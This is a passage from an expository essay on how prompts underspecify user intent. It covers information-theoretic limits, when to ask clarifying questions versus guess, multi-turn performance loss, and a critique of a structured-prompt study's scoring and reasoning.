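In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks. Of 203 queries that the researchers rewrote after seeing an answer, 176 (87%) had a last version containing information that the first lacked. In 45% of those 176, the first version lacked limits on the scope, such as a period or place. In 37% it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer.

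The sample contains only queries that someone chose to rewrite, so the 87% isn't the share of all queries that omit something. The answers may also have changed what the researchers wanted or taught them the right terms.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark queries and gave both versions to three agents. With the shortened queries, the agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. Answers to these queries met the original needs less well, but the cited sources supported them about as often. Checking an answer's citations therefore won't reveal whether it addresses the wrong question.

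A vague request can also be easier to satisfy. *ReqEvolve* (2026) tested a system that changes software in response to short descriptions of what users want. It succeeded on 93.2% of flawed descriptions, most of which left something out, but on only 87.5% of well-formed ones, probably because more results count as acceptable when a request is less specific. The higher score is accurate if the user would accept any of those results, but it is too high if the user had something definite in mind, because it measures how well the result matches the wording of the request rather than the intent.

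None of these four studies recorded what users wanted before they wrote, so none estimates H(G|P) in bits. Wen and colleagues' design would be the easiest to adapt, by asking the researchers, before they send the first query, to note the scope and preferences they have in mind.

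## Adding what the prompt leaves out

A prompt that states only the length and the intended reader leaves the tone and the use of figures open, so no model can match all of the user's wishes more than 25% of the time. Only new information from the user or the user's surroundings can raise that limit. The value of a source, as with a saved memory, depends on how much it adds to the prompt.

Often the easiest way to supply missing details is to write a fuller prompt. Adding "formal tone, no figures" settles both open choices in a few words, and the user doesn't have to wait for a reply first. But users can't easily tell which details a model would guess correctly, so they may spell out the obvious and omit what matters. With a clarifying question, the model picks a detail it can't guess and the user supplies it.

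An example, such as an earlier summary the user liked, can convey preferences that the user would struggle to put into words, but it also has incidental features. Suppose its tone always matches what the user wants now, but its use of figures matches only half the time. The example then gives 1 bit, about tone, and a model that also copies the use of figures is guessing. A second example with the same tone but no figures would show that the figures were incidental. Files also differ in how much they reveal about what the user wants. A company style guide might settle the tone of every summary, while a folder of invoices probably gives no information about tone.

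Showing several drafts suits users who don't know what they want until they see it. The undecided essay writer in *DiscoverLLM* couldn't have described the right tone in advance but might have recognised it in one of four openings.

### What an answer can add

Suppose the model reads the prompt, asks a question Q and receives an answer A. Like any other reply from the model, Q adds nothing about the intent by itself, so the chain rule gives

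I(G;P,Q,A) = I(G;P) + I(G;A|P,Q).

The last term is the value of the question in bits. It is also a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

I(G;A|P,Q) = H(A|P,Q) − H(A|G,P,Q).

The first is how uncertain the answer is before the user gives it. The second is how uncertain it would still be for someone who already knew the intent. A good question therefore has an answer that the model can't predict but that the intent determines.

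If the user picks one of k options, the uncertainty about which one they will pick is at most log₂ k bits, so their answer can't give more information than that. The limit is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 2 bits for a question with four options. A reply in the user's own words can give much more.

The table applies this to the four intents that remain when the user hasn't mentioned tone or figures.

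| Question | Information | Chance of a correct guess afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 25% |
| "Formal or plain?" | 1 bit | 50% |
| "Do you want a formal summary with figures?" | 0.811 bits | 50% |
| "Formal or plain?", answered wrongly one time in ten | 0.531 bits | 45% |

"Formal or plain?" splits the intents evenly and always leaves two. When asked whether they want a formal summary with figures, a quarter of users say yes, which leaves one intent, and the rest say no, which leaves three. The entropy of this answer is h(1/4), or 0.811 bits. The chance of a correct guess is 1/4 from the users who say yes plus 3/4 × 1/3 from the others, or 50%. In the last row, errors reduce the information in the answer by h(0.1), or 0.469 bits.

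Two questions can raise the success rate equally even if one provides more information. With M equally likely intents and accurate answers, any question with k possible answers raises the best success rate to k/M, however unevenly it divides the intents. The extra information helps only if the model can ask again. With four intents, asking "Formal or plain?" and then asking about figures brings the success rate to 100%, while starting with a question that singles out one intent brings it to only 75% after a second yes-or-no question.

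When some intents are more common than others, a more informative question can even raise the success rate less. Suppose a quarter of the people who ask for "a letter to my landlord" want to report a repair, a quarter want to give notice, and the rest are split evenly among eight rarer purposes. Asking whether the letter has one of the two common purposes gives one bit of information but raises the success rate only from 25% to 31%, because a yes leaves the two equally likely. Asking whether it is about a repair gives only 0.811 bits but raises the success rate to 50%. A model that can ask only one question should choose the one with the highest expected success rate, not the one that gives the most information.

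### Choosing among drafts

A user who picks one of n drafts gives the model at most log₂ n bits, the same limit as for answering a question with n options. Choosing among four summaries that cover every combination of tone and figures can therefore supply the 2 missing bits. If the model instead samples four summaries at random, some will probably repeat a combination, and the combination the user wants will be among them only about 68% of the time.

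The information gained from a user's choice between two drafts also depends on how the drafts differ. If they differ only in tone, the choice gives 1 bit. If one is formal with figures and the other is plain without them, a user who wants a formal summary without figures will find each draft half right. If such users pick at random, the choice gives only 0.5 bits.

Both pairs contain the right summary half the time, so a user who just takes the better draft does equally well with either. But if the model then asks another yes-or-no question, it can determine the intent completely only after the first pair.

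Reading four one-page summaries and choosing one takes much longer than answering two short questions, which would give the same 2 bits. Drafts make more sense when they are quick to review, like titles or logos, or when users can judge a result more reliably than they can describe it.

### When to ask and when to guess

A question is worth asking if the expected improvement is greater than its cost. Let s₀ be the chance of success if the model guesses now, s₁ the chance after an answer, V the loss from a wrong output, and c the cost of the question in the same units as V. The model should ask if

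V(s₁ − s₀) > c.

Suppose a wrong summary wastes five minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes 20 seconds. With four equally likely intents, asking "Formal or plain?" raises the success rate by 25 percentage points and saves 75 seconds on average, so the model should ask. If only the reader is uncertain and 95% of users want a lay summary, a perfectly reliable answer saves 15 seconds on average, so the model should write the lay summary without asking.

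Decision theorists have studied this problem as the value of information since the 1950s and 1960s, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to papers by Lindley and Howard. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to language model agents in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when asking questions carried a high penalty. One alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, ignores the stakes. Being 90% sure may be enough for a summary but far too little for a diagnosis.

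Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what other work the agent and the person have. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent has more reason to ask immediately if it can work on something else while it waits. But if it can find the missing detail itself, the person is free to help with other tasks.

#### Unreliable answers

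A user's answer to a question can be informative without improving the model's best guess. Suppose 90% of users want a lay summary and 10% want an expert one, and users answer wrongly 10% of the time when asked which they want. The answer gives about 0.21 bits of information about the user's preference. But a user who answers "expert" is equally likely to want either version, so the model's best success rate is still 90%.

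*CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule for yes-or-no decisions in which the agent acts on whatever answer it gets. If we measure the penalty for asking as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake, the agent should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong exceeds that fraction plus the chance that the answer is wrong. In this example both chances are 10%, so asking isn't worthwhile even if the penalty for asking is very small.

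A second answer can change this. If the user's mistakes are independent, two answers of "expert" make the expert version nine times as likely as the lay one, and the best success rate rises to about 97%. Neither answer alone would improve the success rate, so a model that plans only one question ahead would never ask the first. If the burden of asking is small enough, the model should ask once, then ask again only if the user says "expert".

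### Experiments on choosing questions

To calculate the value of a question, a model needs a list of possible intents to test it against. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues tried this in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), using a game where the model had to identify an animal with ten yes-or-no questions. At each turn the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, proposed five questions, and answered each question for each animal. It then asked the question that split the list most evenly.

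This led to better guesses than asking the model for a question directly. The advantage was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, so current models may gain less. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities instead of equally made the results worse, which suggests that those probabilities didn't match well with what people had in mind.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems. The model could propose a test case and ask whether it was right, or propose an input and ask what the program should return. After four questions, choosing them by expected information produced more accurate programs. Asking for the output could give more information because it has more possible answers, though a person would need more effort to work it out. (The paper gives the largest possible gain as growing with log(|H|/n), for |H| possible solutions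 and n answers. This is the uncertainty that remains after an even split. The gain is log n.)

Their calculation assumes that the intent fully determines the answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and subtracts from the answer's entropy the uncertainty that would remain if the intent were known. In its example, a game about identifying a celebrity, the answer to "Thrash vs. death metal?" has 0.89 bits of entropy, but it would be almost as unpredictable if we knew who the celebrity was. The question therefore gives only about 0.01 bits of information about the celebrity, while "European?" gives 0.80.

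Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with up to 20 questions for each. A second language model answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target.

| How the model chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Largest expected information | 93% | 86% | 64% |

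Choosing questions by expected information beat direct questioning by 37.4 percentage points on average. Part of the gain came from discarding candidates that contradicted earlier answers. When GPT-4o used its own guesses without this filtering, its success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, even though all the earlier answers were still in its context.

These games are easier than most requests because each has one right answer and a fairly reliable player. In a second experiment, the models asked 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten. Choosing questions by expected information helped here too, but choosing those with the least predictable answers was no better than asking directly. People's answers about taste are often vague, so an unpredictable answer may reveal little about what they like.

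#### Coding agents that can ask

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests coding agents on 500 real software problems under three conditions. The agent gets the full description, a shortened one, or a shortened one with the chance to question a simulated user who has the full version. The difference between the first two conditions measures how much performance the agent loses without the missing details, and the difference between the last two measures how much it recovers by asking.

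The agents didn't ask anything unless their instructions told them to, so a product designer can't assume that an agent will ask just because it can. The simulated user also knows which files need changing, and the full description may not include that information. If an agent does better after asking, it may have learned where to make the change rather than what the user wanted.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 incomplete requests for new software. After talking to the client, each agent gets one score for answering questions about the requirements and another for whether its program passes every acceptance test. A high first score with a low second score means the agent learned the requirements but couldn't build the software. If the first score is low, the agent didn't learn enough about the requirements, and more programming skill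 alone wouldn't have fixed that.

### When the same information arrives in pieces

Asking questions spreads the information about a request over several messages, and models often use it less well that way. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One arithmetic problem begins "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later messages give the number of snowballs Jay needs, how fast Jay makes them and how fast they melt.

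Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when it received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction lost very little information. By the last turn, the conversation leaves about as little uncertainty about the task as the single message does. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from how well the models use the information they have.

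The size of the drop varied by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.8 to 36.3 when it had to call other programs, but only from 54.8 to 46.2 when it wrote captions for tables. On average, a model's best attempts at a task got only 16% worse, while the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models often answered before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept those assumptions even after the user supplied the missing details.

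Repeating information helped the models, though it added nothing new. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the ordinary conversations, 76.6 when a final message restated everything, and 93.0 with the original instruction.

Models could do better with real users, because a model gained nothing by asking for everything at once when the simulated user never gave more than one detail at a time. They could also do worse, because Laban and colleagues counted the best answer from each conversation, which gave the models several tries, and because their simulated users never changed their minds.

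#### Newer models

The problem is smaller in newer models, but it remains. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the same kinds of task on five models. Splitting the instruction lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may lose less.

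Li and colleagues also replayed the conversations after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right-or-wrong score, this corrected about half of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. The model became much more reliable at calling other programs but worse at programming. An earlier reply can mislead a model with a wrong assumption, but it can also contain useful work or a question that the user's next message answers, so deleting every earlier reply isn't a good general remedy.

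Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss on factual questions that require several steps. Ten models lost 17% on average when they answered from memory and 11.7% when they could consult documents. The loss with documents rose to 16.3% if the search used only the user's latest message instead of all the messages. In that case some information really is missing, because the search never receives the earlier clues.

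*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to misunderstood intent, not to a lack of capability. Some misunderstanding is unavoidable early in a conversation because the first message leaves so much open, but by the end the user has stated every detail. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on arithmetic problems by training the models to handle such conversations, so the conversations must have contained the necessary information.

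This loss makes asking a question less useful. In the summary example, an answer about tone raises the best success rate from 25% to 50%. If the model then performed a third worse because the information came in two messages, it would succeed only about 33% of the time, losing most of the gain. The Decoder reports that the researchers suggest asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starting a new chat with that summary. An application could do this automatically after the user answers its questions.

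### Learning from many weak signals

A model can also learn what someone wants without asking, from a series of weak clues such as which suggestions they accept. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how fast this can work, using the case of robots that people control with brain signals. The user has one of K equally likely goals, and at each step a decoder produces either a noisy guess at that goal or no guess.

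Let y₁, …, yₜ be the first t observations, r the probability that a step produces a guess, and I(G;Z) the information in one guess. The bound is

I(G;y₁,…,yₜ) ≤ t r I(G;Z).

To prove it, write the left-hand side as the entropy of all the observations minus their entropy given the goal. The first entropy is at most the sum of the entropies of the individual observations. If the observations are independent given the goal, the second is exactly the sum of their individual entropies given the goal. The total information is therefore at most the sum of what each observation gives alone, which is r I(G;Z). Fano's inequality then implies

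probability of error ≥ 1 − (t r I(G;Z) + 1)/log₂ K.

For our 16 intents, suppose every message contains a clue worth 0.25 bits. Reducing the error to 10% then takes at least 11 messages, or at least 21 if only half of them contain a clue. It may take many more, because later clues partly repeat earlier ones. For example, one answer about tone that is wrong one time in ten gives 0.531 bits, but two such answers together give only 0.742 bits.

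#### When the clues aren't independent

The bound assumes that once we know the goal, one observation gives no further information about the others. This assumption fails if a user misunderstands the word "formal" and gives the same wrong answer each time. The second answer then adds no information, so the bound still holds but is too generous. Kim and colleagues expect correlated signals to have this effect.

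Dependence can also make the bound fail. In the "same as last time" example, the bound would be 0 bits, but the user's words and the record of the previous document together give 1 bit. Someone who applies the bound to a conversation has to check whether one clue is needed to interpret another, as is often the case when a message refers back to an earlier one.

The theorem also excludes observations that depend on the system's own actions, so it doesn't cover clarifying questions. We can use the chain rule for those, because it doesn't require independence. Each answer with k options adds at most log₂ k bits given everything before it, so t answers add at most t log₂ k bits. Identifying one of 16 intents therefore takes at least four yes-or-no questions, and four can be enough if the answers are accurate.

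#### Goals that look alike

More observations don't always help. Kim and colleagues show that if two of K possible goals produce exactly the same distribution of observations, the error never falls below 1/K. If every goal produces a different distribution, the error of the best guess eventually falls exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate that depends on the hardest pair of goals to tell apart. In their simulations with four goals, among decoders with the same 50% accuracy, the worst left the robot with about seven times as much accumulated distance from its target as the best.

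For the same reason, if liking figures doesn't affect what people write, a model could read hundreds of a user's messages without learning whether they like figures, but it would find out by asking them one direct question.

The user's goal also has to stay the same. If they change their mind, earlier observations are evidence about something they no longer want. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes treat a withdrawn request as if it still applied. A longer history could then make the output worse, even if every message was accurate when the user wrote it.

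## A published claim checked: structured and machine-expanded prompts

In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, Peng argues that structured prompts leave less uncertainty about what a user wants, H(G|P), and that this reduces the uncertainty left by the output, H(G|O), "through the data processing inequality". The study is large, and one of its main results concerns prompts that a machine expanded from a single sentence. The expansion can't add any information about the user.

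### The study

A structured prompt sorts a request under headings. Peng's format, 5W3H, has eight: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Two widely used alternatives, CO-STAR and RISEN, have six and five headings respectively.

Peng used 60 tasks in Chinese, English and Japanese, such as writing a travel guide to Tokyo or analysing competition in China's electric car market. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every task from six kinds of prompt, for a total of 3,240 outputs. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each output from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the user's likely intent.

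| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.463 |
| 5W3H as raw JSON, a data format | 4.141 |
| 5W3H written by hand | 4.683 |
| 5W3H expanded by a machine from the one sentence | 4.930 |
| CO-STAR written by hand | 4.978 |
| RISEN written by hand | 4.983 |

Machine expansion raised Gemini's average score by 1.006 points, Claude's by 0.217 and GPT-4o's by 0.178. Peng calls this pattern "weak-model compensation", because Gemini had the lowest score with one-sentence prompts.

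Peng created the 5W3H format, founded the company behind the platform that generated the expansions, and ran the study alone. The paper discloses Peng's role in the format and the platform, and the data are public.

### Checking the argument

The study has tasks but no users with intents recorded in advance. If the intent is simply which of the 60 tasks to do, the one-sentence prompt already identifies it, so H(G|P) is zero and a structured prompt can't lower it. A structured prompt could reduce H(G|P) only if users who type "Write a Tokyo travel guide" want different guides. The study provides no information about what those users would want or how often, so H(G|P) has no definite value. Peng acknowledges that the study had no independent statement of each intent and measured no entropies.

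If such users exist, a structured prompt that includes the original sentence can't leave more uncertainty about their intent on average than the sentence alone, and it leaves less if they fill in the headings with their own wishes. The first half of Peng's argument is therefore plausible for prompts that users write themselves, but in this study the experimenter or a machine supplied the details.

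The scores also don't track how much information a prompt contains. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026), an earlier study of the same three languages, compared the same specification written as JSON and as ordinary prose. The two versions leave the same uncertainty about the intent, but in English the JSON scored 2.450 and the prose 4.228. In the later study, the handwritten 5W3H prompts in English scored below the one-sentence prompts for all three models. Gemini's average, for example, fell from 4.450 to 3.950.

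The Markov property is plausible for the main experiment because each output came from a separate model call. Machine expansion only adds a stage to the chain, which then runs from the sentence to the expansion to the output.

The next step of the argument fails. The inequality only gives a lower bound on H(G|O), and reducing that bound doesn't necessarily reduce H(G|O) itself. Peng also needs to assume that the model makes good use of the extra information.

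GPT-4o's results in Japanese show why that premise needs evidence. Its average score fell from 4.950 to 4.600 with the machine-expanded prompts. Travel guides kept a perfect score, while business and technical tasks averaged 4.400. Peng suggests that following eight headings at once was too much for the model on complex tasks in Japanese.

The scoring may have contributed to this drop. According to Peng, the judge's comments mention missing data and visual elements that the expanded prompt had requested. But Peng also states that the judge received only the original task and the first 8,000 characters of the output. If the judge saw the expansion, GPT-4o may have lost marks for leaving out things no user had asked for.

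Yang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a more detailed prompt can give a user worse results, because they checked each requirement separately. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When prompts included 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet many that didn't. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to include improved Llama's results by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

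H(G|P) also cannot explain why Gemini gained more than Claude, because it is the same for every model. The difference must come from the models or from the scoring.

### Why machine expansion raised scores

Let E be the expanded prompt. The machine computed it from the sentence P, so the data processing inequality gives H(G|E) ≥ H(G|P). If E also contains the original sentence, a reader of E knows everything in P, so H(G|E) ≤ H(G|P). Together,

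H(G|E) = H(G|P).

The expansion therefore leaves the same uncertainty about this user's intent as the sentence did. Peng's first inequality, that structured prompts lower H(G|P), is false for these prompts, although they scored 0.467 points higher.

Peng comes close to this conclusion in the later *Intent Signal Theory*. One theorem there covers a single exchange without memory or retrieval. If the prompt omits a detail that the model can't infer from its training, such as the particular clients a company has in mind, no processing can recover it. This is a sound use of the inequality, although the result depends mostly on the assumption that the prompt and the training contain almost no information about the detail.

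#### Better defaults

An expansion can help by describing what most users want. Suppose 90% of the people who ask for a guide to Tokyo are visiting for the first time, but the answering model writes for returning visitors by default. An expansion that adds "for first-time visitors" raises the share of users who get a suitable guide from 10% to 90%. It contains no information about which kind of visitor is asking. It helps because it uses the expanding model's information about users in general to replace a default that suits few of them.

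Peng's platform appears to work this way. According to *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026), it infers the audience from the task's typical professional context, the time and place from conventions in the field, and the length from typical outputs.

An expansion can also list possibilities without choosing among them. A sample specification from the platform, for a five-day guide to New York, gives the audience as first-time and returning tourists, including solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends. A guide that follows this specification may suit many people, but nobody could tell from the guide who had asked for it.

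Defaults are less useful when someone wants something specific. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly assigned 1,893 people to one of three versions of an image generator and asked them to reproduce a target image, so the intent was known. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using the older DALL-E 2. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts for DALL-E 3 without users' knowledge, 58% of that improvement disappeared. The rewriting often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. These systems date from 2023, and newer models may rewrite prompts more faithfully, but they still have no way to determine which unmentioned details the target contains.

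#### A judge that shares the defaults

The judge in Peng's study scored outputs against the user's *likely* intent, so an output written for a typical user can get the top score whoever wrote the prompt. If the expanding model and the judge predict similar intents for a typical user, expansion will raise the score even for a user who wanted something unusual.

The judge may also reward outputs for looking complete. A follow-up, *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026), removed one heading at a time from full specifications and had the same judge score the outputs. Two people then rated 40 outputs with perfect overall scores, of which 25 missed some of the specified details and 15 covered nearly everything. Their ratings averaged 3.12 for the first group and 3.90 for the second.

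The judge scored even good outputs about a point higher than the raters did, and the gap was nearly 0.8 points wider when details were missing. The samples are small, and the two raters agreed on the overall score hardly more than chance would predict, so their averages are better evidence that the judge's score is unreliable than of what the right score would be.

Changing the judging standard can change the result. In Peng's earlier three-language study, the judge checked outputs from structured prompts against the full specification, but inferred the likely intent for one-sentence prompts. Machine expansion scored below the single sentence in English (4.233 against 4.489) and Japanese (4.389 against 4.639). It scored slightly higher in Chinese, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The models, the expanding system and the sampling settings also differed from those in the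 later study, so the standard may not be the only reason for the reversal.

The original Chinese-language study shows how an uneven scoring standard can favour short prompts. All 180 outputs from one-sentence prompts scored a perfect 5 for following the user's constraints, because those prompts contained no constraints to break.

#### Scores near the top of the scale

The highest possible score was 5, so Claude could gain at most 0.222 points and gained 0.217. Gemini could gain 1.044 and gained 1.006. Both gained almost everything the scale allowed, so the difference between their gains mostly reflects their starting scores. Peng mentions this explanation but prefers weak-model compensation, partly because Gemini almost caught up with Claude. With both scores near the maximum, however, the models would appear to converge even if they still differed considerably.

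The comparison between formats has the same problem. With 540 outputs per format, RISEN's average of 4.983 means that at most 9 of its outputs scored below 5, so there was hardly any room for another format to do better. Peng also reports that scores varied up to 24 times less between languages with structured prompts, but scores that are almost all 5 can't vary much.

Either better defaults or a judge that shares them could explain why scores rose in the first place, but the limited scale can't. The study doesn't distinguish between the two possible explanations. Better defaults probably helped some outputs, since a model that has to guess will do better if it guesses what most people want. How much they helped is unclear without a record of what actual users wanted.

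### The user study

Peng also asked 50 people to try three prompts on a task of their own, with their usual AI model. They started with one sentence, then sent the unedited machine expansion, and finally sent the expansion with any changes they wanted. Their average satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.16 for the sentence, 3.66 for the unedited expansion and 4.04 for the edited one.

These ratings come from people who had a real task in mind, so they are more relevant to intent than the judge's scores. Only the edits could add information about what the user wanted, so the first increase, of 0.50 points, must have come from something else, such as better defaults. We would expect new information to contribute to the second increase, of 0.38 points.

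But every participant used the prompts in the same order. By the third attempt, they had seen two answers to the same task and had more practice in judging what the expansion should contain. They may also have expected each version to improve on the last. Peng calls the fixed order a fundamental limitation and accepts that the results almost certainly mix the benefit of structure with the effects of learning and repetition.

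Ratings from the sixteen participants who said the expansion needed no changes might help separate these effects. Their second and third prompts were presumably identical, so if their satisfaction still rose, repetition or chance would be the likely reason. The paper doesn't report this group's ratings separately.

Some participants may also have changed what they wanted. One had to design a survey about flood response and didn't know where to start until the headings led them to decide on its purpose, audience and length. The expansion may have helped this person form an intent instead of recovering one they already had.

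The sample was also unrepresentative. Peng recruited participants through personal networks and social media, and 64% worked in technology or engineering. A few participants mistook the expanded prompt for the finished answer, which may have lowered the prompt's ratings.

### An experiment that could test the claim

Peng calls the information-theoretic argument an analogy and says a rigorous version would need a defined set of intents with measurable probabilities, evidence that the output depends only on the prompt, and numerical predictions that an experiment could contradict. The summary example can supply all three.

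1. Give each of 400 participants a report and, as in the earlier measuring procedure, one of the 16 wishes at random.
2. Ask each participant for a one-sentence request. Expand it by machine, save that version, and then let the participant edit it before seeing any output.
3. Add a control prompt, a single expansion of "Summarise this report" that is the same for everyone and so gives 0 bits about the assigned wish.
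4. Send all four prompts to several models through a stateless API, several times each.
5. Show raters each complete summary without its prompt, and ask them which length, reader, tone and use of figures it has. Compare their answers with the assigned wish.
6. Use the log loss of guessers, as before, to estimate the uncertainty that the prompts and the outputs leave.

Collecting every prompt before anyone sees an output prevents the order effect seen in Peng's user study. Scoring the four choices separately avoids relying on one overall impression. In Peng's follow-up, the judge's scores for individual details correlated much more strongly with people's ratings (0.695) than its overall scores did (0.251). *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that ask questions, similarly separates whether an agent has recovered every hidden requirement from how well it performs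 the task.

When a participant's sentence neither mentions nor hints at a choice, the theory predicts that the summary will match the assigned wish half the time, with or without machine expansion, however good the model is. The model can't do better by choosing a default, because both options are equally common. With 400 participants, chance could move the result by about 5 percentage points either way. A consistently higher match rate would mean that information about the wish had reached the model by some other route, or that the sentences contained hints the researchers had missed.

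A judge could score the same summaries for overall quality, as in Peng's study. If expansion raised that score while the match rate stayed at 50%, the judge would be rewarding something other than a better match to the user's intent.

To test the explanation based on defaults, we would repeat the experiment with unequal probabilities, such as nine in ten participants wanting a lay summary. Unedited expansion could then raise the match rate for the reader to as much as 90% by making "lay" the default. The control prompt should help about as much, since it can contain the same default without using anything the participant wrote.

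The participants' edits could raise the match rate in both versions of the experiment, depending on the model. Jahani and colleagues separated the effects of better prompts and a better model by also sending prompts written for one image generator to the other. Sending every prompt to every model would separate them here too, and show how much of any fall in H(G|P) carries over to H(G|O) for each model.
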